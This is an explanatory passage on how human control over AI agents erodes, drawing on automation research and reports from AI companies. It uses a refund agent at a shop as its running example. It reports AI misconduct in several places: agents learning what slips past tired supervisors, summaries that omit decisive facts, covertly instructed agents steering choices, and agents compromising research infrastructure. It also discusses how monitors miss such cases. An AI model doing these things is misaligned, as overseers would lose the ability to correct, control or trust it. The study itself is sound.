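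The model's case for leaving a subordinate alone fits AI agents less well. In a company, people who expect the boss to overrule them have less reason to investigate, so a boss can gain by interfering less. Aghion and Tirole even find that it is always best for a firm to overload its bosses somewhat, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to meddle. An AI agent doesn't lose motivation when someone overrules it, so the shop has no such reason to check less. The problem is instead keeping the people motivated. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can give a decision to a person or to an AI system. If the organisation needs the person to keep putting effort into learning about the options, it is more likely to let that person decide, and it may invest less in making the AI reliable.

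Aghion and Tirole also treat $\alpha$ as fixed, although they mention that a boss might raise it through recruitment and training. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), delegating to an AI agent differs from delegating to a person in that the agent's memory and skills can keep changing after someone gives it authority. People also learn on the job, but a manager who has worked with a clerk for years would probably notice if the clerk began giving money to everyone who sounded disappointed.

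Two further assumptions make the model too optimistic for the shop. An uninformed subordinate in the model admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas a language model may confidently recommend something without any basis. In the 12% of cases where neither side knew the answer, the manager might then approve a made-up recommendation. The model also assumes that the principal loses nothing from an unsuitable choice, but a $400 refund to someone who was owed nothing costs $400. If each unsuitable choice lost 50 points instead of zero and $\alpha$ were 0.3, approving blindly would yield an average of $0.3 \times 100 - 0.7 \times 50 = -5$ points, and the manager would do better to refuse everything.

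But an uninformed manager can still guard against harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where some options would hurt the principal, and an uninformed principal can refuse to sign until the subordinate supplies checkable evidence that rules those options out. Similarly, the manager could refuse any refund for lateness that arrives without the courier's delivery record. This takes much less work than investigating each complaint, and it restores some of the manager's control over refunds. It works only if the record comes straight from the courier, because a summary written by the agent isn't the same kind of evidence.

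### How supervisors lose the ability to check

So far, $E$ has fallen because the manager chose to check less, but a manager who wants to check may no longer be able to. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how this happens to operators of chemical plants and similar processes. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think operators are unreliable. The operators still have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which are the jobs that automation makes hardest to do well.

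Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may have become an inexperienced one, and will have to step in when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops only through use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. A manager who answered complaints for ten years before the agent arrived may sense that a story about a lost parcel is implausible. Their successor, who has only approved recommendations, has had less chance to learn to spot such stories.

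Operators also lose track of what the system is doing, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over has none of this background and must decide with very little information.

Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way of checking those decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

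Two more habits weaken supervision of AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A manager might read the delivery record, see that the parcel was only two days late, and still approve the refund because the agent recommended it. Approval fatigue sets in when requests keep coming and people stop paying close attention to what they approve, so a manager may spend all day approving refunds and still have an $E$ close to zero. Neither habit fits neatly into Aghion and Tirole's model, where effort produces information and an informed principal always acts on it.

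*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings these problems together in an argument about AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an automated system erodes the abilities needed to supervise it. The paper includes no experiment of its own and relies on other research, which supports some parts of the claim better than others.

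A multicentre observational study by Budzyń and colleagues examined the risk that doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. This resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in operators, though an observational study can't exclude every other explanation. There is also early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but it isn't much help in judging whether a supervisor would notice a bad refund. Research on experienced software developers is more relevant. Developers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Together, these findings make it plausible that long use of AI weakens people's skills and that supervisors take shortcuts, but they don't establish that supervising agents causes the decline. To test that, researchers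 would have to follow people who supervise agents for months and compare them with people who do the same work by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and the person has to authorise a whole series of steps as they happen. Overseeing an agent is harder, but only evidence over time can show how well people will adapt to it.

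Their most worrying argument is about agents that learn from approval. A tired supervisor tends to approve proposals that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, the system may produce more such proposals, which people then scrutinise even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as possible but have not observed it. The shop could create it with a small change to its software, which currently saves replies that earn five stars. If the software also saved the recommendations that the manager approved, the agent would gradually learn what gets past the manager on a busy afternoon. An agent that doesn't adapt could still exploit a gap in the manager's attention by accident, but it couldn't get better at doing so.

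Even a rested and skilful supervisor needs to be able to see what a system is doing. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening in frontier models.

### The person who takes the blame

Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. After an accident, people often blame someone anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who serves as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technology at their own expense.

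Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full throughout, and they concluded there was too much water. They then shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

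Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic problems and asked for better control-room design, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish objects that the coverage singled out the operators and paid much less attention to the people who had designed the control room, or to the managers who had put up with clogged filters for weeks. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

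The accident also complicates the lesson from Aghion and Tirole. The operators had the formal authority to override the machine, and instead of approving what it was doing, they overrode it based on bad information. A local journalist later said the plant would have recovered on its own if they had left the pumps alone. So giving people more power to intervene can make things worse if they don't also get the information to use it well.

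A supervisor who does nothing can end up in the same position. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Bainbridge thought people could keep up this kind of monitoring for about half an hour. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

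Suppose the shop's manager hires a clerk to approve refunds and gives the clerk 60 recommendations an hour. The supplier who pays for the refunds complains, and the manager discovers that the clerk approved every one. The clerk's name is on each refund, but one minute per case isn't enough to look up a delivery and read a conversation. A fairer way to assign responsibility would be to ask who could have changed how much the clerk knew. The manager could have changed the workload and arranged access to the courier's records, but the clerk could do neither. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar idea that was gaining support among legal specialists in the 1990s, that the fewer activities a director or parent company has to oversee, the more liable it should be for what goes wrong in them.

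### Getting real authority back

Many designers would reply that bad interfaces cause these problems, and that people can supervise well if the software presents the right questions. Shared rules are one attractive idea. Users would state in advance what an agent may do, instead of approving every action, and the software would apply their rules everywhere.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional background in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an AI model review the actions. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something,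 and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules were the worst protected. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

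This happened mostly because of the rules people chose. They picked "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Each person set four rules, so the group had 35 people. Each of them faced seven overreaching actions, or 245 in total, so about 60% went through. The 20-point difference implies that people who reviewed every action still let through roughly 40%.

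The experiment covered only one simulated day of 18 actions, so it can't measure fatigue that builds up over weeks. That makes the result more discouraging in one way, because people approved the wrong actions even without weeks of fatigue. But the agent wasn't spending their real money, and they might have been more careful if it had been. Yan compared only three complete designs, so the result doesn't show that every interface would fail. A version that pressed people to choose "never" more often might have done better, though it would also have blocked some actions they needed.

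Asking less often, but at better moments, is a more promising approach. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that constant requests lead people to consent superficially, out of habit. They would save people's attention for actions that are consequential, hard to reverse, very uncertain or likely to affect someone other than the user. Developers seem to say little in public about how they do this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on agents, including 46 research papers. They found clear evidence of records for monitoring what an agent does in 37 of the sources, but only six made it clear where a person or a policy could step in. The sample favoured detailed sources, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. But a record of an agent's actions lets people decide whether an action goes ahead only if they can read it before the action takes effect.

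Deliberate pauses can help too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors write down their own decision before they see the agent's, and they cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which devices that force people to think reduced overreliance on AI. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike such systems. At the shop, the manager would open the complaint and the delivery record, decide what the customer is owed, and only then see the recommendation. This restores real authority in the model's sense, because the manager is informed. It also takes about as long as handling the complaint without an agent, so the manager has time to do it for only some refunds.

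The case for breaks and rotation is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues propose both but test neither. Rest should help with fatigue, but a rested manager who has no delivery record is still uninformed. Rotation also conflicts with situation awareness. If people can watch closely for half an hour but need a quarter of an hour or more to get a feel for the process, half-hour shifts would leave at most fifteen minutes of informed supervision. Rotating people between supervising the agent and answering complaints by hand makes more sense because it maintains their skill. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that wasn't possible. She warned that a simulator can't include faults nobody knows about. With an adaptive agent, the practice cases also go out of date as the agent learns new mistakes.

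The shop can't tell from the overrule rate whether any of these measures works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the supervisor catches. The shop could slip in 20 wrong recommendations a month and, before any money goes out, cancel those the manager approves. A manager with an $E$ of 0.6 would catch about 12 of them, compared with one for a manager with an $E$ of 0.05. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop can reduce that risk by revealing each planted error afterwards, so that the manager doesn't blame the agent for it. The errors should also resemble the agent's recent behaviour, because a manager who catches obviously wrong refunds for unbroken lamps may still approve a plausible story about a late parcel.

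## Which decisions pass out of human hands first

A manager who approves refunds without reading them still has the right to decide, but no longer really decides. Running an adaptive agent involves many other decisions, and people don't lose them all at once. The order matters because a shop that still controls what the agent remembers can probably regain control of individual refunds, but it will struggle to keep up with what the agent learns if those refunds are all it controls.

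### Three ways to lose a decision

A person really makes a decision if a different answer from them would have changed the result and they would have answered differently if the relevant facts had been different.

A company can remove the step at which a person makes a decision. If a shop raises the limit on refunds its AI agent can issue without approval from $100 to $500, nobody has to approve a $300 refund any more, and the agent pays it before a manager can object.

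A company can also keep control of a decision in name only. The manager can still refuse a refund but approves every one the AI recommends, whether the parcel came two days late or twelve. Approval fatigue often causes this.

Loss of control is hardest to notice when the information a person is shown settles the decision before they make it. Suppose the agent summarises each complaint and leaves out the delivery date. A conscientious manager reads every summary and approves a refund for a parcel that was one day late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic trial in which each participant had an AI agent with covert instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. The figure alone doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway, but it is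 high enough to make a person's approval poor evidence that they made the decision themselves.

Each kind of loss needs its own test. The shop can find an abolished decision by asking who could have refused a particular refund before the money went out. Planted errors, described in the last section, reveal a decision that exists in name only, but a careful manager with a bad summary from the agent fails that test just as an inattentive one does. The shop could tell the two apart by giving the manager the original messages and delivery records for some complaints and seeing whether the answers change.

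### Seven decisions about an adaptive agent

The refund agent has at least seven decision points if we separate those within a single complaint from those about the agent itself.

| Decision point | What it means at the shop | Who settles it in June |
|---|---|---|
| What information counts | Whether to rely on the courier's records or the customer's account | The manager chose the sources; the software picks the past examples |
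| How to do the task | Whether to apologise, send a replacement or pay | The agent |
| Each single action | Whether to pay this customer $40 | The agent up to $100, the manager above that |
| Review of the result | Whether the shop really owed the refund | Nobody, apart from a look at the totals on Fridays |
| Which self-made changes to keep | Whether a reply or a lesson enters the memory | The software, using star ratings |
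| What the goal is | Whether to please customers or pay what the shop owes | The manager on paper, the ratings in practice |
| Whether to release or stop | Whether to switch on a new version or pause this one | The manager |

Whoever decides what information counts influences all the other decisions in the table. The choice of which changes to keep also affects the other decisions. For example, once the software had saved the lesson about disappointed customers, the agent handled complaints differently and, in effect, had a different goal.

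### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers had terms for dividing up such decisions long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing what to do, the paper uses a ten-level scale, which runs roughly as follows.

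| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects the case for reporting |
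| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Refunds above $100 are at level 5, because the manager has to approve them. Smaller refunds are at about level 8, because the manager can look them up but usually doesn't. The manager can stop a refund at both level 5 and level 6, but at level 6 every refund goes through if the manager is away.

Which stages are automated matters as much as the level of automation. Two shops could both keep large refunds at level 5, but one manager reads the courier's record while the other reads the agent's summary. Only the second shop has automated the analysis, and its manager may be losing control of the decision at that stage.

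Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to ask first how a given level of automation would affect people's workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. They were more comfortable with high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information than for making risky decisions. This is sensible for a radar display that shows every aircraft, but less safe for an agent that writes a persuasive paragraph about a complaint, because the paragraph can determine what the reader decides.

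The four stages also cover only how a system performs a task, not how the system itself is changed. In the shop, if the software learned that the manager always approves refunds for broken glass, and it could edit its own rules for when to ask, those refunds might move up the scale from level 5 to level 8 without anyone choosing the new level.

### Why the last human step comes under the most pressure

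Suppose a company builds software in five stages: planning, writing, testing, reviewing and preparing the release. Each stage takes a person 20 hours, but an agent can do any of them in one hour.

| Stages handed to agents | Total hours | Human hours | Speed-up from the latest handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 81 | 80 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 62 | 60 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 43 | 40 | 1.4 times |
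| 4 | 24 | 20 | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.8 times |

Every handover saves 19 hours, but the saving makes more difference as the total shrinks. The first handover cuts the project from 100 hours to 81, which a busy company might barely notice. Once agents do four of the stages, the remaining human stage takes 20 of the 24 hours, and handing it over makes the project almost five times faster.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about the limits of parallel computing. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

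$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With four of the five stages handed over, $p=0.8$ and $s=20$, so the project runs about 4.2 times as fast as it did at the start. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't raise the speedup above 5 while a person still spent 20 hours on the last stage. A company that buys better agents and sees little improvement will look for the bottleneck and find that it is the stage a person still does.

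Pistillo and colleagues use this argument to explain why AI companies keep handing more of their research over to AI. They quote Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its model Claude are waiting for human input around 80% of the time, which is close to the 83% in the example. But an idle agent costs little, and one person can run several at once, so the waiting doesn't necessarily delay the company's work by that much.

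This calculation is based only on how long a step takes, not on its purpose. Suppose that approving a release takes one hour on top of the five stages. While people do everything, that hour is 1% of the total, and removing it would save little time. Once agents do the rest in five hours, it is 17%. The pressure to take a decision away from people can therefore grow because the work around it has sped up, even if the decision itself takes no longer than before.

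The risk of mistakes, however, is a reason to keep the last stage in human hands. If a serious fault takes 400 hours to fix, handing over that stage to save 19 hours is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a fault by less than about 5 percentage points. If customers or suppliers bear three-quarters of the damage, the company loses only 100 hours and could tolerate an increase of 19 points. Competition makes the 19 hours even more valuable. We therefore expect companies to hand over long, easily checked steps first and to keep short decisions where mistakes would do them serious harm.

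A company can also relieve the pressure without giving up the decision by adding a second reviewer. If the work divides evenly, this would cut the last stage from 20 hours to 10 and the project from 24 hours to 14. Some delays are unavoidable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that no AI can learn what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed, or hold an election earlier than the constitution allows.

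### Users who approve less and interrupt more

The best public data on how people hand individual actions over to AI comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it asks for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users can also let it approve everything automatically, and they can interrupt it while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

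Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have given up many small decisions but still decide when to intervene, which is the decision that matters.

Experienced users may instead interrupt more often because they attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong. They could still be missing a larger share of the mistakes, since an interruption rate doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. People also gave various reasons for interrupting. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

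Some of the rise in automatic approval may be unrelated to trust. Everyone starts with manual approval because it is the default, and Anthropic notes that part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after 20. Both explanations are probably true of some users, but we can't determine how many from the data.

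Interrupting is weaker than approving in one respect, because the agent has already started. This often does little harm in programming, since people can test code and restore an earlier version. Only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. The refund agent's payments are harder to reverse, so a shop manager who adopted the programmers' habits would be taking a bigger risk.

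People also seem to supervise harder work less closely. In that wider sample, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

Claude Code often decides when to bring a person in. On complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. These stops are useful, but the agent also chooses which options to offer. A user who relies on its questions will see the problems it is unsure about, but may miss mistakes it makes with confidence.

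Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the next step, in which software takes over the approvals. Users had been accepting 93% of permission requests, which made the requests look like a poor use of their time. The users may have been careless, or most of the actions may have been fine. In auto mode, reading files and editing files within the project need no approval, and a separate AI model judges riskier actions. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software brings in the user.

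The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what someone wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted in August 2026 that auto mode still would not have prevented 11% of the cases in a later evaluation. Anthropic recommends auto mode for people who would otherwise approve everything, not as a replacement for careful review where the stakes are high. Users still write the policy on what to trust and what to block, so they make one decision about rules instead of hundreds about actions.

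### Inside the AI companies

AI companies are a useful place to look for signs of later losses of control, because they have the most capable agents and the strongest reasons to hurry. Pistillo and colleagues call these companies' delegation of their own research and development to AI agents "Handoff". They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about research direction and release. They find that delegation has gone furthest in doing the work, less far in reviewing it, and least far in making decisions.

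There is strong evidence that AI agents already do much of the work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November the share was over 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 for November. At that ratio, a researcher who could check work in a fifth of the time an agent took to do it would spend more than nine hours a day on checking alone.

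Review is also passing from people to automated systems. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. This figure covers monitoring for dangerous behaviour, not engineers' review of the changes they merge.

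Software chooses which one in 2,000 flagged transcripts a person will read, and summarises them first. Even careful reviewers may never see the case that mattered. Anthropic had not extensively tested the summaries or the human review that follows, according to its August risk report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues.

Ordinary code review has passed less far out of human hands. An automated reviewer at Anthropic reads each proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website. Anthropic still describes its engineers as directing and reviewing, but it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

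The report by Pistillo and colleagues is weakest on decisions. They write in the summary that decisions such as safety assessments and deployment "are increasingly handed off to AI agents", and support this with Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. Later in the report, Pistillo and colleagues write that humans still control consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

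They also cite, as an early sign of agents making decisions, a project in which agents designed every experiment. The project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic reports that two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents chose the experiments, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

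Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 agents will develop their successors with no human direction, review or authorisation, and cite OpenAI as one source. But OpenAI's stated aim for March 2028 is an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI could remove the supervision after reaching that goal, but it hasn't announced that it will.

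A person can closely direct a project even when agents write nearly all of its code, by telling them what to write and sending back half of it. Records from OpenAI suggest that people still do a good deal of this. Over the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

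METR examined the same question from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI speeds up research mostly by helping researchers, and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them.

Deciding what to try next in research may be the next choice to pass from people to AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's choice to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows rapid improvement on the small decisions that add up to a research direction, but not that Claude has better judgment overall, because the test deliberately used moments when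 people had chosen badly. Whoever allocates computing power also decides, in practice, which ideas get tested. At Google DeepMind, agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

So far, people still decide when to release or stop AI systems. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for deployment. Other research continued, some of it under tighter controls.

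A decision to stop is better evidence of human control than an approval. Someone who approves every training run may only be following a routine, but someone who halts a run the company wanted has clearly changed the outcome. People who decide on releases also depend on test results, and Pistillo and colleagues write that AI agents now generate test data and summarise and analyse evaluation findings. If an agent left a worrying result out of its summary, even careful people might approve the model in good faith.

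### An operator who couldn't read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and notes. She gave up review from the start, since she had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't realistically read the code line by line. Her case doesn't fit the fixed order that AI companies might suggest, in which people give up each decision as agents become able to make it.

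She kept other decisions. She described each feature, approved or revised the plan, and tried out the result on a private copy of the system. Nothing entered the live version without her approval, and the coding agents had no access to live data. At the end of a session, agents could propose lessons for later work, but she decided which ones the system stored, which nobody does at the shop.

She supervised best what she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. For hidden properties she relied on other software, some of which gave misleading results. Monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without triggering an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned results, so a check that failed to run didn't affect the score.

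As an example of that last fault, suppose 100 checks should run, 20 never start, and 76 of the other 80 pass. The report shows a pass rate of 95%, but counting every check that should have run gives 76%. The operator would still be the one approving the release, but the missing 20 checks would have influenced her decision before she saw anything.

In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. Because the software could act on its own diagnosis, the error immediately led to a wrong action. The operator learned to verify her checks by deliberately recreating failures and confirming that the right check failed.

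Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks the operator had accumulated with four outside security references and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. That is encouraging for someone without training, but it doesn't establish that the platform was secure. The study covers one person and one system, and it relies on project records and two interviews with the operator, who had an incentive to judge her own method favorably. Still, it shows that someone can stop reviewing the code early on and keep control of what goes live and what the agents remember.

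### What people want to hand over

People's wishes could slow or speed up the handover. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, such as booking travel, managing money or coping with distress, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do all of it.

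People wanted to hand over the whole task in 15% of the answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. Answers varied widely by subject. For communication, such as translating or arranging appointments, 25% wanted to delegate everything. For mental health and emotional support, 10% wanted to delegate everything and 32% wanted to delegate nothing. Personal finance divided people, with 17% of answers at one extreme and 19% at the other.

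The survey also asked people who were open to some automation how they wanted the AI to do the task. Wheeler and colleagues interpret the replies as a preference for bounded autonomy, in which AI does much of the work and a human keeps the important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the 2,156 classifiable replies explicitly reserved review, choice or the final say for a human. The question didn't mention oversight, so people who left it out may have taken it for granted or may not have thought about it. If they hadn't thought about it, a designer who builds exactly what they ask for could also leave it out.

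People who had already used AI for a task wanted somewhat more automation of it, even after the researchers allowed for trust, expected savings and other differences. This could mean that experience makes people more willing to hand over control, as the Claude Code data suggests, or that people who already liked automation were more likely to have tried it. A survey about imagined tasks can't show which explanation is right. All the participants also had experience with AI, and most liked it, so the general public may be more cautious.

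In about 16% of the replies, people asked for an AI that would adapt to their preferences, history or circumstances. Wheeler and colleagues sorted the replies into eight categories, none of which concerns who should approve what the AI learns about the person. People who want an agent to get to know them may not think of this as a decision.

### The order, its exceptions and a decision nobody handed over

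The evidence suggests a rough order, in which people first give up decisions about how to do a task and about single actions. They give up review next, because agents soon produce more than anyone can read. They are beginning to hand over the choice of what to try next, but they still mostly set the goals and decide on release. The evidence for this order comes largely from software development, where computers can check much of the work and people can undo many of the mistakes. A hospital or a court might keep people deciding on single actions much longer, since one wrong action there can do lasting harm.

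The order also has exceptions within software. The operator of the healthcare platform gave up code review immediately but kept control over individual releases. An agent with permission to edit files may still need approval to delete a database, because the order depends on how much harm a mistake could do as well as how many hours a step takes.

Decisions about what information counts don't fit the order well. They can move to software very early, when someone adds a summary or filter to help a busy reviewer, and few people would call that giving up a decision. This makes the later stages look safer than they are, because a company may truthfully report that people approve every release while software decides what those people know about the model.

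In the update loop described earlier, software proposes and selects the changes by default, so the shop's manager never had the decision to keep a self-made change. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions they reserve for humans. Their examples include large training runs, deployments, shutdowns and the choice of which version of a model to develop further, but not what a running agent may keep in its memory. A survey that asks companies which decisions they have handed over would also miss this one, since they can truthfully answer that they haven't handed over any.

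To control that decision, the shop would have to add a step where a person makes it. The manager can't approve hundreds of saved replies a day, but could approve the lessons drawn from them, as the healthcare operator did, starting with any lesson about to enter the agent's opening instructions. There might be two or three of those a week, and the sentence about disappointed customers would have been one of them.

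## The power to stop a system and to undo what it did

If the manager approves a bad lesson by mistake, the shop can still switch its agent off. People treat stopping a system as the last safeguard because it takes little understanding of what went wrong. A manager who can't tell which of 500 memory entries is faulty can't repair the agent, but can stop it from paying anyone else. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments".

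People use "stopping" and "undoing" for at least four powers, and someone can have one of them without the others.

| Power | At the shop | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting | The manager pauses the agent for an afternoon | The faulty lesson, which works again after the pause |
| Shutting down for good | The shop cancels the software and staff answer complaints | The refunds already paid |
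| Returning to an earlier version | The manager restores the memory from March | The refunds, and any copies of the lesson elsewhere |
| Reversing effects in the world | The shop pays the supplier back | The agent, which may do the same tomorrow |

A shop that kept no copy of its agent's memory from March can pause the agent but can't restore the version it approved. Even switching a system off directly may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and may achieve nothing if it has already passed its work to other agents (Carey and Everitt, *Human Control*, 2023).

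### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt also worked out when an off switch protects the person who holds it. In their model, $H=0$ means the person asks the system to stop, and $S=0$ means the system and everything working on its behalf have stopped. $U$ is how good the result is for the person, with zero as neutral, and $U_{S=0}$ is how good it would be if the system stopped. $k$ is what the person knows when deciding.

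| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$ | The system always stops when someone tells it to |
| Vigilance | If $E[U \mid k] < E[U_{S=0} \mid k]$, then $H=0$ | The person asks whenever stopping would be better on average than continuing |
| Caution | $E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$ | Stopping does no net harm on average |

The "do" in the first formula means that the system must stop even if the order comes when nobody would normally give it. Unnecessary stops don't count against vigilance, so someone who always asks the system to stop is perfectly vigilant, though they get no use from the system.

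The averages in the second formula depend on how the agent really behaves, not on what the person believes about it. A manager who lets the agent run because of how it behaved in March isn't vigilant if letting it continue is now worse than stopping it.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the expected result is at least zero. The proof goes through every situation the person might be in:

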